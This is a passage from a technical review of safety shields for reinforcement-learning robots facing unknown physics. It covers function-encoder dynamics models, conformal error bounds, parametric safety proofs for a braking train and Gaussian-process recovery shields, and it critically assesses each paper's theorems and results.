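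The second result, in an appendix to the revised version, is that a larger $\beta$ tightens CPO's bound on how much one update can raise the cost. The derivation doesn't support this. CPO's bound contains the factor $\epsilon$, which measures how different the new policy's choices are in future cost. The derivation starts from the fact that $\epsilon$ can't exceed $C_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $C_{\max}$ is the largest cost per step, and ends with a limit of $C_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ plus a term that shrinks as $\beta$ grows. The starting limit is tighter and doesn't depend on $\beta$, so whether a larger $\beta$ helps has to be tested in the experiments.

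### A dynamics model built from a few networks

The second part has to predict the next state under physics it has not met before. It uses a function encoder, the same idea that the diabetes study of Kwon and colleagues later adapted to glucose forecasts. Here the unknown function $f$ takes a state and an action and returns the next state, and every setting of the hidden parameters gives a different $f$. The model writes each one as a weighted sum of $k$ neural networks, the basis functions:

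$$f(x) \approx \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j\, g_j(x), \qquad x = (s,a).$$

Ingebrand, Thorpe and Topcu (2025), in *Function Encoders*, find the weights by least squares, which has a closed-form solution:

$$c = \begin{bmatrix} \langle g_1,g_1\rangle & \cdots & \langle g_1,g_k\rangle \\ \vdots & \ddots & \vdots \\ \langle g_k,g_1\rangle & \cdots & \langle g_k,g_k\rangle \end{bmatrix}^{-1} \begin{bmatrix} \langle f,g_1\rangle \\ \vdots \\ \langle f,g_k\rangle \end{bmatrix}.$$

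The inner product $\langle f,g\rangle$ is the average of $f(x)\cdot g(x)$ over the recorded transitions. The matrix is $k \times k$ regardless of the amount of data, so a robot can recompute the weights as it moves. The solution requires that no basis function is a weighted sum of the others on the recorded data. This condition can fail if the robot has only driven gently.

Training the basis functions repeats three steps. For each recorded environment, the algorithm computes the best weights for the networks as they currently are. It then measures how far the weighted sums are from the recorded next states. Finally it adjusts the networks to reduce

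$$\frac1n\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}\Big\|f_\ell-\sum_j c_j^\ell\, g_j\Big\|^2 + \sum_{j}\big(\|g_j\|^2-1\big)^2,$$

where $\ell$ numbers the environments. The second sum keeps each basis function at about unit size. Without it, a network could double its output while its weight halved, with no change in the prediction, so nothing would stop the networks from growing or shrinking without limit.

For the robots in Safety Gymnasium, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues used three basis functions, trained on 1,000 episodes. The three weights on these functions complete the shield's prediction model. The policy also receives the weights, along with the state, as a description of the current physics.

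### Which new physics the model can represent

Ingebrand and colleagues divide new functions into three types by their relation to the training functions. The easiest are weighted averages of the training functions. Others are weighted sums with negative weights or weights above 1, so they can be far from all the training data and still be represented exactly. The hardest are not weighted sums of the training functions.

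This is a different distinction from whether a parameter lies inside the training range. Take a robot whose acceleration is $u-\phi v$, where $u$ is the motor command, $v$ is the speed and $\phi$ is an unknown drag. Training covers $\phi=0.5$ and $\phi=1$. A drag of 2 is well outside the range, but

$$u-2v = -2\,(u-0.5v)+3\,(u-v),$$

so the model can represent it exactly. A few transitions are enough to find the weights −2 and 3.

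For the braking car, by contrast, no weighted sum of the training functions can match the true deceleration at $\mu=0.3$. On all its training roads, the car delivers any requested deceleration $u$ up to 4.9 m/s² in full, so every weighted sum is proportional to $u$ up to that point. At $\mu=0.3$, the true deceleration stops rising at 2.94 m/s². The weights can still fit some of the data, but the prediction will be wrong for gentle requests, hard ones or both.

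Safety Gymnasium mixes the two cases, because damping enters the equations of motion roughly like drag, while friction involves a threshold. The revised paper therefore tests prediction accuracy directly, on 200 episodes with parameters outside the training range. The function encoder was about as accurate as two networks that received the true parameters, and more accurate and stable than a transformer (the kind of network behind language models) that had to infer the parameters from the same 100 transitions. The comparison with the informed networks slightly favors the function encoder, though, because they were extrapolating too. They trained on multipliers between 0.3 and 1.7 but received values such as 2.5 in the test.

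Varying the number of basis functions between 3 and 12 changed how fast training converged but made little difference to the final accuracy. Three weights are enough even though five parameters vary, perhaps because some parameters have similar effects on the motion, as friction and gravity do for the braking car.

### From past errors to an error bound

The shield needs a bound on how wrong a prediction might be. Conformal prediction is a general method for computing such a bound from past errors, without assuming anything about the shape of their distribution. It does assume that the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

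Suppose a model has made four predictions, with errors of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.09. If the next error is exchangeable with these, it is equally likely to have any rank among the five, from smallest to largest. So there is an 80% chance that it is not the largest, and is therefore at most 0.09. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) gives the general argument, which works for any prediction method because it depends only on ranks.

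For a failure probability $\delta$ of 2% and 100 past errors, the bound $\Gamma$ is the second-largest of those errors. The next error exceeds it with probability $2/101$, just under 2%.

The adaptive shielding system takes its past errors from the first 100 steps of each episode. The paper argues that these errors are exchangeable with later ones because the hidden parameters stay fixed for the whole episode. But fixed parameters only keep the rule that produces the next state the same, which doesn't make step 10 and step 500 interchangeable. A robot that starts from rest may spend its first 100 steps moving slowly, when predictions are easy, and turn sharply at high speed later. Its early errors would then be too small to set the bound for the rest of the episode.

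Even with exchangeable errors, the 2% failure rate is an average over all steps, but the bound matters only near hazards. If the shield acts on 10% of steps and all the errors that exceed the bound happen there, the bound fails on 20% of those steps.

The shield also compares several actions and prefers those with the largest predicted distance from the hazard. An action can rank highest because it is safe or because the model overestimates its distance, so prediction errors tend to be worse for chosen actions than for typical ones.

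### Adjusting the bound as errors arrive

Adaptive conformal prediction drops the assumption of exchangeability. Gibbs and Candès replace the fixed level $\delta$ with a working level $\delta_t$, which changes after every prediction:

$$\delta_{t+1}=\delta_t+r\,(\delta-\text{miss}_t).$$

Here $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the error exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise, and $r$ is a step size. (They write $\gamma$ for $r$, but in this report $\gamma$ is the discount factor.) A miss lowers the working level, so the next bound is at least as wide for the same set of past errors.

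With $\delta=0.02$ and the step size $r=0.005$ used in the paper's experiments, a miss lowers $\delta_t$ by 0.0049 and a correct bound raises it by 0.0001, so it takes 49 correct bounds to cancel one miss. Starting from 0.02, five misses in a row push $\delta_t$ below zero. The bound is then infinite, and a shield that used it could not verify any action for about 45 steps.

Gibbs and Candès prove that, for any sequence of data at all,

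$$\Big|\,\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \text{miss}_t-\delta\,\Big| \;\le\; \frac{\max(\delta_1,\,1-\delta_1)+r}{T\,r}.$$

As $T$ grows, the share of misses approaches $\delta$. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this as a weaker guarantee than the usual one, because it holds on average over the stream of data. A robot may not operate long enough to benefit. With the numbers above, the guarantee only keeps the share of misses within 22 percentage points of 2% over 900 steps. Narrowing that to 1 point takes 19,700 steps, but in these tests the hidden parameters change after each episode. Gibbs and Candès argue that little improvement is possible without knowing how well the initial level suits the data.

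In practice the miss rate will often be much closer to the target. In Gibbs and Candès's own test on stock prices, the share of correct bounds over two-year windows stayed near the 90% target, while a fixed level failed badly for some stocks during the 2008 financial crisis. But a two-year average is a poor guide to the chance of a miss on any particular day, and a robot can hit a hazard in one step.

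### How the shield chooses an action

The shield combines the prediction and the error bound at each step.

1. If the robot is far enough from every hazard, the policy's action goes through unchanged. In the first version's experiments the threshold was 0.275 in the simulator's units of length.
2. Otherwise the shield draws several candidate actions from the policy, and the function encoder predicts the next state for each.
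3. Each candidate gets a safety score.
4. If some scores are positive, the shield picks at random among the few candidates with the highest positive scores. If none is positive, it takes the candidate with the highest score anyway.

The score is

$$\text{score}(a) = \text{predicted margin} - 2L\,\Gamma.$$

The margin is a number that is positive in safe states. For collision avoidance, it is the distance from the robot to the nearest hazard minus the required distance. $L$ limits how fast the margin can change with its inputs. The factor of 2 appears because the model predicts both the robot's position and the hazards' positions as the robot's sensors will report them, and each prediction may be off by $\Gamma$.

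If $L=1$ and the predicted margin is 0.30, an error bound of 0.12 gives a score of $0.30-0.24=0.06$, so the action passes. An error bound of 0.16 gives $0.30-0.32=-0.02$, so the action fails.

The bound affects the robot's behaviour less than this suggests. At any step, $\Gamma$ is the same for all candidates, so a larger $\Gamma$ lowers every score equally and leaves their order unchanged. If the shield always took the best candidate, it would choose the same action whatever $\Gamma$ was. Since it picks among several, $\Gamma$ can rule out some of the weaker ones. Once the shield has taken over, most of its protection therefore comes from choosing actions with large predicted margins. A better-calibrated bound mainly lets the designer see how often the chosen action counted as verified.

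The shield predicts only one or two steps ahead, so it may not predict a collision until no action can prevent it, as with the braking car. The fixed threshold in step 1 helps when the robot is slow, because it triggers the shield early, but a fast robot, or one on a slippery floor, needs more distance.

In an appendix, the revised version relates the shield to forward invariance, the property that barrier functions certify. If the margin can fall by at most 0.10 per step, for example, a robot with a margin of 0.15 will still have at least 0.05 after the next step. Another drop of 0.10 could then be a violation, and the argument, which covers only one step, does not show that any action can prevent it. SafeDPA's barrier condition addresses this by requiring that every state in the safe set have an acceptable action.

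### The theorem about the cost rate

The main theorem bounds the long-run cost rate in an environment with any given hidden parameters. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of steps on which no action has a positive score. On the other steps, the shield finds a verified action (assuming it draws enough candidates), and a violation then requires a prediction error above $\Gamma$, with probability at most $\delta$. On steps without a verified action, the theorem assumes the worst, that a violation always happens. Together,

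$$\text{cost rate} \;\le\; (1-\varepsilon)\,\delta+\varepsilon \;=\; \delta+\varepsilon(1-\delta).$$

With $\delta=0.02$ and $\varepsilon=0.10$, the bound is 11.8% of steps. Of this, 10 percentage points come from steps without a verified action. A smaller $\delta$ wouldn't reduce that part and would probably increase it, because $\Gamma$ would be larger and fewer actions would have positive scores.

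The theorem allows any $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1. In a crowded scene on a slippery floor, $\varepsilon$ could be close to 1, and the bound would then allow a violation on nearly every step. The bound holds separately for each setting of the parameters, which makes it more informative than a bound on the average over environments. But each setting has its own $\varepsilon$, which nobody knows before deployment.

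The proof also assumes that the error exceeds $\Gamma$ with probability at most $\delta$ at every step, which adaptive conformal prediction doesn't provide. A small change to the argument avoids this assumption. A violation can only occur on a step where the error exceeded the bound or where the shield had no verified action. The share of violations is therefore at most the sum of those two shares. In the long run the first share approaches $\delta$, by the result of Gibbs and Candès, so

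$$\text{long-run cost rate} \;\le\; \delta+\varepsilon.$$

For the same numbers, this gives 12% instead of 11.8% and does not require exchangeability. Steps on which the bound is infinite count toward $\varepsilon$. The limit on speed remains, because reaching the long run may take many thousands of steps under the same physics.

During the first 100 steps, the shield is still collecting its calibration errors, so it has no $\Gamma$ to subtract and treats the predictions as exact. The function encoder also has the least data about the new environment during these steps. The theorem concerns a long-run average, which no fixed number of early steps can affect, so a robot could violate the constraint on all 100 steps without contradicting the theorem. In a 1,000-step episode, those violations alone would produce a cost rate of 10%.

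### How the claimed guarantee changed

The project page, *Runtime Safety through Adaptive Shielding*, still has the title and abstract of the first version. The full title includes "provable guarantees", and the abstract claims a proof that the method satisfies probabilistic safety guarantees and yields optimal policies among those that meet the constraint. The page also calls the bound on the average cost rate tight.

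The revised version has a new title and a more modest abstract, which says that prediction errors in the shield "connect with bounds on the average cost rate". This is a fair description of the theorem. The bound depends on the prediction errors and on how often the shield runs out of verified actions. It applies to a long-run rate, so it doesn't guarantee that any single episode will be safe.

The revised theorem still includes the claim that an optimal policy with the shield added maximizes expected reward, but the proof covers only cost. The shield replaces some of the policy's actions with the ones farthest from hazards, which will often earn less reward. When that happens, the shielded policy earns less than the original policy, and the paper doesn't rule out a safe combination of policy and shield that would earn more.

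### The test environments

The main experiments use two simulated robots, Point and Car, on four tasks each. In Goal, the robot drives to a target among hazards. In Button, it presses a button, and in Push, it moves an object to a target. In Circle, it follows a circular path without leaving a permitted region.

At the start of each episode, the simulator multiplies gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction by random factors. These factors range from 0.3 to 1.7 in training, and from either 0.15 to 0.3 or 1.7 to 2.5 in the tests. In the Circle tests, however, damping is always high because the simulator became unstable at low values.

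The tests also add two hazards in Goal, Button and Push. Circle's layout stays the same, so the effect of the new physics is easier to isolate there.

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues trained each method with three random seeds and compared theirs with six established algorithms. Those algorithms can't infer hidden parameters, so they received the true multipliers as inputs. The adaptive system was at a disadvantage because it had to estimate the physics from its own transitions. But in the first version's setup, it also had an advantage over the baselines, because its function encoder learned from an extra million steps (1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps) before the policy's own 2 million steps of training began.

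Knowing the parameters was not nearly enough for the established algorithms to handle changing physics. In a separate experiment, RCPO, PPO-Lag, CPO, CUP and two versions of the algorithm from *Saute RL* were trained both with constant physics and with physics that changed every episode, with the multipliers supplied as inputs in the second case. For the Point robot, total return fell from 25.87 with constant physics to 16.49 with changing physics, while total cost rose from 18.0 to 38.41. Part of the increase in cost may be unavoidable, because some settings are harder to control safely even for an optimal policy. The rest is presumably because the algorithms had to learn many kinds of behaviour in the same number of steps.

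### Cost rates at the end of training

The revised paper reports cost rates at the end of training, averaged over the last 20 rounds. The next table shows these rates in percent for RCPO, which is given the true parameters, and for RCPO plus the training term ($\beta=1$) and the shield. The last four columns differ in the number of candidate actions the shield draws. The last row is a simple average of the eight rows above it.

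| Task | RCPO | 5 candidates | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Goal | 2.50 | 2.27 | 2.29 | 1.96 | 2.34 |
| Point-Button | 1.69 | 2.43 | 1.98 | 2.19 | 1.58 |
| Point-Push | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Point-Circle | 2.47 | 1.38 | 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.87 |
| Car-Goal | 2.23 | 2.12 | 1.84 | 2.51 | 2.65 |
| Car-Button | 1.89 | 1.86 | 1.92 | 1.99 | 1.52 |
| Car-Push | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
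| Car-Circle | 1.58 | 1.28 | 1.44 | 1.88 | 1.49 |
| Average | 1.70 | 1.58 | 1.64 | 1.73 | 1.56 |

The full system was safer than RCPO in 19 of the 32 combinations and less safe in 13. On Point-Goal it was safer with every number of candidates tested, at 1.96% to 2.34% compared with 2.50%. On Point-Button it was less safe with 5, 10 or 20 candidates. The averages differ by at most 8%. With three seeds and standard deviations often between 0.2 and 0.7 points, most of these differences could be due to chance. The results suggest that the system was not consistently safer than RCPO in training, but was about as safe without access to the parameters, which is useful in itself.

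The table shows no pattern of improvement as the number of candidate actions grows, even though the shield has more actions to choose from. The paper attributes this to high prediction errors, which can give an unsafe action a good score, and to randomness in the sampling. It leaves both problems for future work.

It's also hard to see what the shield adds to the training term. On Point-Circle, RCPO with the training term alone had a cost rate of 1.55%. Adding the shield gave 1.38% with 5 candidates but 1.81% to 2.16% with more. On Point-Goal, the cost rate was 2.37% with the training term alone, and adding the shield lowered it by 0.03 to 0.41 percentage points. The return there was 15.93 with the training term alone and 12.83 to 16.40 with both.

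The gains were larger with PPO-Lag, which was less safe to begin with. The full system had a lower cost rate than plain PPO-Lag in 24 of 32 combinations. On Car-Circle, it reduced the rate from 2.57% to between 0.93% and 1.49%. But on Car-Goal, its rate was higher with every number of candidates, at 3.43% to 3.79% compared with 3.36% for plain PPO-Lag.

The most striking result came from the training term alone, which lowered PPO-Lag's cost rate on Point-Circle from 13.38% to 2.15%. The reported improvement of as much as 520% is the decrease divided by the new rate; relative to the original rate, the reduction is 84%. The return also fell, from 30.90 to 26.07, and plain PPO-Lag varied a great deal on this task, with a standard deviation of 6.74 points across its three seeds.

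None of these runs came close to zero violations. In the first version, all agents trained with a cost limit of zero, and every entry in the table exceeds that limit. A violation rate of 2% means about 20 unsafe steps in a 1,000-step episode.

### Results under new physics

The paper presents its evidence on unseen physics, its main subject, in scatter plots of return against cost rate, without a table. In the first version's plots, the full system was in or near the high-return, low-cost region on all tasks. Using only the training term or only the shield also worked well, though less reliably. CPO had low cost rates but lower returns, while PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag had high returns and high cost rates. In the revised version, the authors again conclude that their method best balances return and cost.

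This is encouraging, and stronger than the training results. Knowing the true parameters may have helped the baselines less here, because a network trained only on multipliers up to 1.7 won't necessarily respond well to 2.5. The function encoder's weights also move outside their training range, but the shield's predictions can remain accurate if the new dynamics are close to a weighted sum of the training dynamics. Without a table, we can't calculate the safety generalization gap precisely or separate the effect of the extra hazards.

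In the first version's tests, the shield took over on about 6% to 23% of steps, depending on the robot and the task. The full system added little running time compared with TRPO-Lag. A Car-Goal episode took 2.80 seconds instead of 2.52. The largest increase was 14%, on Point-Goal, and the full system was slightly faster on Car-Circle. The diabetes shield made evaluation about 40 times slower, but the Safety Gymnasium shield predicts only a step or two ahead, and only near hazards.

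One more test used a different kind of robot, the HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that moves in a plane. Its constraint is a speed limit, which was tightened from 3.0 to 2.0. Fourteen hidden parameters varied, including friction, body segment lengths and motor strength. Their multipliers ranged from 0.7 to 1.3 in training, and from 0.4 to 0.7 or 1.3 to 1.6 in the test. The function encoder used five basis functions, and the only baseline was RCPO with the true parameters.

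The adaptive system had a better combination of return and cost rate than RCPO in training and testing. The test added no extra hazards, so it isolates the effect of new physics better than Goal, Button or Push. A speed limit is also an easier constraint for a shield that looks only a step or two ahead, because a runner can slow down after slightly exceeding it, whereas a car that brakes too late can't undo the collision. The paper lists tests on physical robots as future work.

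## Shields whose safety is proved for unknown parameters

The adaptive shield in Safety Gymnasium can run out of verified actions. Two other methods keep a safe fallback available at every step. One starts from equations with unknown parameters and a proof that holds for all possible values of those parameters. The other learns the dynamics from data and relies on a backup controller that can return the system to safety.

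### A proof about every possible run

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use differential dynamic logic. This is a formal language for systems in which a computer makes decisions at intervals and physical quantities change continuously in between. A typical safety statement is

$$\text{Init} \;\rightarrow\; [(\text{Ctrl};\, \text{Plant})^*]\, \text{Safe}.$$

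Ctrl is the controller and Plant is the differential equations for the physical system. The star means the two alternate any number of times, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". So if the starting state satisfies Init, the system stays safe however long it runs.

In their introductory example, a train must stop before a point $D$ metres ahead. In each control cycle of up to $T$ seconds it either brakes at rate $B$ or accelerates at rate $A$. Ctrl doesn't choose between the two. It only lists what is permitted, which is braking at any time, and accelerating if

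$$vT + \tfrac12 AT^2 + \frac{(v+AT)^2}{2B} \;\le\; D,$$

where $v$ is the speed. The first two terms are the distance the train covers while accelerating for one cycle, and the third is the distance it then needs to stop.

The proof uses an invariant, a condition that no permitted action can break. Here the invariant is $v^2/2B \le D$, which means that the train can still stop in time. This is the same idea as the recoverable set of the braking car. The proof shows that the condition holds at the start, that it implies safety, and that each cycle preserves it. Since $A$, $B$ and $T$ are symbols, a single proof covers all their positive values. The program KeYmaera X checks every step of the proof.

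The shield follows directly from the proof. It lets the policy's action through if Ctrl permits it, and otherwise applies the brakes.

### A train with unknown brakes

Suppose now that the train doesn't respond exactly as commanded. If the policy requests an acceleration $u$ between $-B$ and $A$, the train delivers

$$a = \theta u + \varphi,$$

where $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are hidden parameters. The controller knows only that $\theta$ lies between $\theta_{\min}$ and $\theta_{\max}$ and that $\varphi$ is at most $\varphi_{\max}$. The brakes then deliver at least $b = \theta_{\min}B - \varphi_{\max}$, and a request to accelerate produces at most $\bar a = \theta_{\max}u + \varphi_{\max}$. The shield permits the request if

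$$vT + \tfrac12 \bar a T^2 + \frac{(v+\bar a T)^2}{2b} \;\le\; D.$$

The proof treats the bounds as symbols too, so it holds for any bounds that contain the true values. Feng and colleagues also require that tightening a bound never makes a safe state unsafe. The controller can therefore switch to tighter bounds during operation without a new proof.

As an invented example, suppose the train travels at 20 m/s, with $A = B = 1$ m/s² and $T = 1$ s. The true values are $\theta = 0.9$ and $\varphi = 0$.

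| What the controller knows | Guaranteed braking | Stopping distance | Distance needed to permit full acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta$ from 0.6 to 1.2, $\varphi$ up to 0.1 | 0.50 m/s² | 400 m | 474 m |
| $\theta$ from 0.85 to 0.95, $\varphi$ up to 0.04 | 0.81 m/s² | 247 m | 292 m |
| True values | 0.90 m/s² | 222 m | 263 m |

The train has to begin full braking 400 m before the stopping point with the first set of bounds, but can wait until 247 m with the second.

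The check printed in the paper has a mistake that affects gentle braking. It uses $\theta_{\max}$ for every request, which overestimates the braking when $u$ is negative. Suppose the train is 400 m from the stopping point and the policy requests $u = -0.6$. With the first row's bounds, the printed check passes. But if the true values are $\theta = 0.6$ and $\varphi = 0.1$, one second later the train has 380 m left and needs 390 m to stop. Using $\theta_{\min}$ for negative requests fixes this. The paper's case studies, whose proofs KeYmaera X has checked, use other models.

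### Narrowing the bounds

The controller narrows the bounds by measuring the train's actual acceleration, with noise of known size. Two measurements $\omega_i$ and $\omega_j$ under different requests give an estimate of $\theta$:

$$\frac{\omega_j-\omega_i}{u_j-u_i}.$$

Suppose the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s², and the two requests are 0 and 1. The estimate then has a standard deviation of 0.071. For a bound that fails with probability at most $10^{-8}$, the controller must allow a margin of 5.61 standard deviations, or 0.40, which is too large to be useful. Averaging over 64 separate pairs reduces the margin to 0.05. The 64 measurements at zero request also bound $\varphi$ to within about 0.04. If the averages match the true values, about two minutes of driving gives the bounds in the second row of the table.

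Each new bound has some chance of being wrong, so Feng and colleagues give the system a safety budget, which is the total probability of error it may use up. The three bounds above use $3 \times 10^{-8}$ of a $10^{-7}$ budget, leaving $7 \times 10^{-8}$ for later updates. The system skips any update that would use more than remains. The probability that at least one bound is wrong can't exceed the sum of the individual probabilities, so the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 minus the budget.

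This guarantee has no time limit. Once the budget is used up, the bounds stop improving, but the shield can keep using them. The allowance for noise grows slowly as the error probability shrinks, increasing by only about 50% when the probability goes from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-8}$.

A separate component, the inference policy, decides when to update a bound, how much budget to use and how to weight the measurements. A designer can program it by hand or train it along with the driving policy. The inference policy can take into account which measurements are available but not their values, since otherwise it could keep the favourable ones and discard the rest. For a similar reason, it can't reuse a measurement in a later control cycle.

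### Unknown functions

The unknown can also be a function, such as the slope of the track at each position $x$. Let $f(x)$ be the extra forward acceleration due to the slope. The designer supplies an upper limit $F$ on $f$ and a limit $k$ on how much it can change per metre. A measurement $\omega_i$ taken at $x_i$ then also says something about nearby positions. The system combines measurements with weights $\lambda_i$ that sum to 1:

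$$f(x) \;\le\; \sum_i \lambda_i\big(\omega_i + k\,|x-x_i|\big) + \sigma z_\varepsilon \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise and $z_\varepsilon$ is the number of standard deviations for an error probability of $\varepsilon$. Using more measurements reduces the noise term, but distant ones contribute a larger $k\,|x - x_i|$.

In one case study, $B = 4$ m/s², $F = 2.5$ m/s², $k = 0.002$ and the train is moving at 30 m/s. Using $F$ alone, the controller can assume braking of only 1.5 m/s² and must allow 300 m to stop. If it also has data showing that the track is level at the train's current position, then $f$ can be at most 0.6 m/s² anywhere in the next 300 m. The brakes will therefore deliver at least 3.4 m/s², and the controller must allow only 132 m.

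### Four case studies

Feng and colleagues compared their adaptive shield with the same shield using fixed initial bounds and with an unshielded agent. In the tests, a train ran either on the same track in every episode or on a new track each time. A robot had to find a bridge at night and cross a river. An aircraft had to avoid another aircraft without knowing whether its pilot was following the collision-avoidance rules. The table gives average returns after training.

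| Task | Unshielded | Adaptive shield | Fixed bounds | Crashes in training, unshielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train, one track | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
| Train, new tracks, accurate sensor | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
| Train, new tracks, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94 |
| Robot and river | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
| Aircraft | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

Neither shield allowed a crash during training or testing. The unshielded aircraft still crashed 25 times in 10,000 test steps, and unshielded agents also crashed in three of the other four settings. The adaptive shield recovered much of the return lost with fixed bounds and increased training time by at most 15%.

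In the aircraft task, the agent could receive two independent reports that the other aircraft was following the rules, each with a false-positive rate of $10^{-4}$. One report was not enough to meet the budget of $10^{-7}$, but both together had an error probability of $10^{-8}$, so the agent could rely on them and avoid a drastic manoeuvre.

On the new tracks, the best fixed update schedule depended on the sensor. With the accurate sensor, updating at every step gave a return of 9.6, and updating every 20 steps gave 8.5. With the noisy sensor, updating at every step gave 6.4, and updating every 20 steps gave 8.7. A learned inference policy reached 9.1 with both sensors, better than the best fixed schedule for the noisy sensor and slightly worse than the best one for the accurate sensor.

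The robot learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge. An adaptive shield blocks useful actions until the agent has enough data, so the agent has an incentive to gather information, unlike the braking car.

Only the train-control tasks involve hidden physics. The proof covers any slope within the assumed limits, whether or not the policy trained on it. However, the experiments tested only interpolation, because the test tracks had slopes from the same range as the training tracks.

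The absence of crashes also can't confirm a failure probability as low as $10^{-7}$. The three runs with the noisy sensor contained at least 12,000 training episodes, enough to rule out only failure rates above roughly 1 in 4,000. Feng and colleagues did show that the budget affects how often the train crashes. When they raised it to 0.1 per episode for the same task, the train crashed about 124 times per run, or in at most 3% of episodes, which is still within the budget.

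### A learned model and a backup controller

For systems whose equations the designer can't write down, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses Gaussian processes to learn the dynamics.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Its values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution, and a formula called the kernel sets how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated. After seeing some data, the model gives a mean and a standard deviation for every input. With kernel $k$, noise variance $\sigma^2$ and a single measurement $y$ at input $x_1$, these are

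$$\text{mean}(x) = \frac{k(x,x_1)}{k(x_1,x_1)+\sigma^2}\,y, \qquad \text{variance}(x) = k(x,x) - \frac{k(x,x_1)^2}{k(x_1,x_1)+\sigma^2}.$$

For example, let $k(x,x') = e^{-(x-x')^2/2}$, $\sigma^2 = 0.01$ and $y = 0.5$. At a distance of 0.1 from the measurement, the prediction is 0.49 with a standard deviation of 0.14. At a distance of 2, the prediction is 0.07 with a standard deviation of 0.99, almost the same as with no data. The standard deviation is therefore small only near inputs for which the model has data.

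Goodall uses one Gaussian process for each component of the state. Each process takes the current state and action as input and predicts the change in its component over the next step.

The designer also supplies a backup controller and an invariant set, which is a set of safe states that the system never leaves under the backup controller. For a car in front of an obstacle, the backup controller could be full braking and the invariant set could be all states where the car is stopped.

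At each step, the shield does the following.

1. It predicts the state after one action by the learned policy.
2. From there, it predicts up to $N$ steps under the backup controller, with an ellipsoid of likely states at each step.
3. If every ellipsoid lies inside the safe set and the last one lies inside the invariant set, the policy's action goes through.
4. Otherwise, the backup controller acts.

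The policy can therefore leave the invariant set as long as the backup controller can bring the system back. If the check fails, the backup controller can still recover from the current state, as the check at the previous step established.

The learned policy trains on short simulated runs inside the Gaussian-process model, where a safety violation does no harm. It is still unsafe without the shield at the end of training.

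### The lower bound on the probability of safety

If each check is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon_t$, an episode of $T$ steps is safe with probability at least

$$1 - \sum_{t=0}^{T} \varepsilon_t.$$

With $\varepsilon_t = 10^{-4}$ and 200 steps, this gives about 98%. Every step adds to the total error probability, whereas in the system of Feng and colleagues only bound updates do. An unlimited run therefore needs tolerances that shrink over time. The paper states a tolerance of $10^{-5}$ for its experiments, but most of its printed bounds match $10^{-4}$.

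The theorem requires smooth dynamics, a Gaussian process with accurate error estimates, and predicted states that are close to normally distributed. The last condition often did not hold in the paper's tests. On one obstacle task, 13 of 21 predicted steps failed a test for normality. With 5,000 samples, such tests detect even small deviations, but these can matter when the tolerance is one in 10,000.

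The argument from the ellipsoids to the bound also has a gap. Goodall sizes the ellipsoids so that the prediction at each step is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon_t$, but a recovery succeeds only if the predictions for all its steps hold. With 20 recovery steps, the chance of an error could be up to 20 times as large, and summing it over 200 checks guarantees safety with a probability of only 60%. Allowing each prediction one twentieth of the tolerance would fix this and widen the ellipsoids by only about 19%. The size also comes from a one-dimensional formula, which is correct for a single flat limit such as a wall. In four dimensions, however, an ellipsoid of this size contains only 99.4% of a normal distribution, not 99.99%.

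### Results on ten tasks

The experiments cover ten simulated tasks, including cart-pole, Mountain Car, driving around obstacles and driving under a speed limit. The baselines are CPO, PPO-Lag and two versions of model predictive shielding, MPS and DMPS. MPS and DMPS also use a backup controller, but they were given the exact dynamics and ran without noise. The table gives the return and the probability of safety at the end of training for five of the tasks. MPS and DMPS had a safety probability of 100% on all five.

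| Task | Gaussian-process shield | Better of MPS and DMPS | CPO | PPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, moving | 30.7, 100% | 65.1 | 152.0, 98.0% | 171.0, 81.1% |
| Mountain Car | 91.3, 100% | 85.1 | −30.4, 99.5% | 73.2, 88.4% |
| Obstacle in the way | 22.9, 100% | 20.2 | 15.3, 93.9% | 34.2, 0% |
| Speed limit | 23.0, 100% | 22.8 | 22.9, 97.4% | 22.9, 0% |
| Hopper | 1000, 100% | 1000 | 1005, 97.6% | 624, 0% |

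The new shield reached 100% on all ten tasks by the end of training. It allowed violations early in training because the model had too little data for accurate error estimates. Goodall reports the highest return among fully safe methods on seven of the ten tasks, but two of the seven are ties and most of the other differences are within the margin of error. In the moving cart-pole task, the shield greatly reduced return.

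The result on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state variables, shows how much depends on the backup controller. The invariant set was so small that the shield took over at every step and the learned policy never acted. The 1,000 points are the reward for staying upright for 1,000 steps.

In the cart-pole task, the new method took 1.65 seconds to choose an action with 20 recovery steps and 6.5 seconds with 100. Checking by random sampling took 35.6 seconds for 20 steps with 5,000 samples, and a tolerance of $10^{-4}$ would need about 46,000 samples. The new method is much faster, but if these times are for a single decision, it is still far too slow for a robot that acts many times a second.

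None of the tasks changes a hidden parameter between training and testing. For example, the agent doesn't know the pole's mass and length, but they are always 0.1 and 0.5. The results therefore show that the shield can learn one unknown system, but the experiments don't test whether it can cope with an unseen shift.

### What each system needs from its designer

| | Parametric proofs | Gaussian-process recovery |
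|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Equations with unknown parameters or functions | Smooth, otherwise unknown |
| Limits known in advance | Initial bounds on the unknowns | Largest possible disturbance |
| Noise | Known distribution | Normal, with known variance |
| Fallback | Part of the proof | Backup controller and invariant set |
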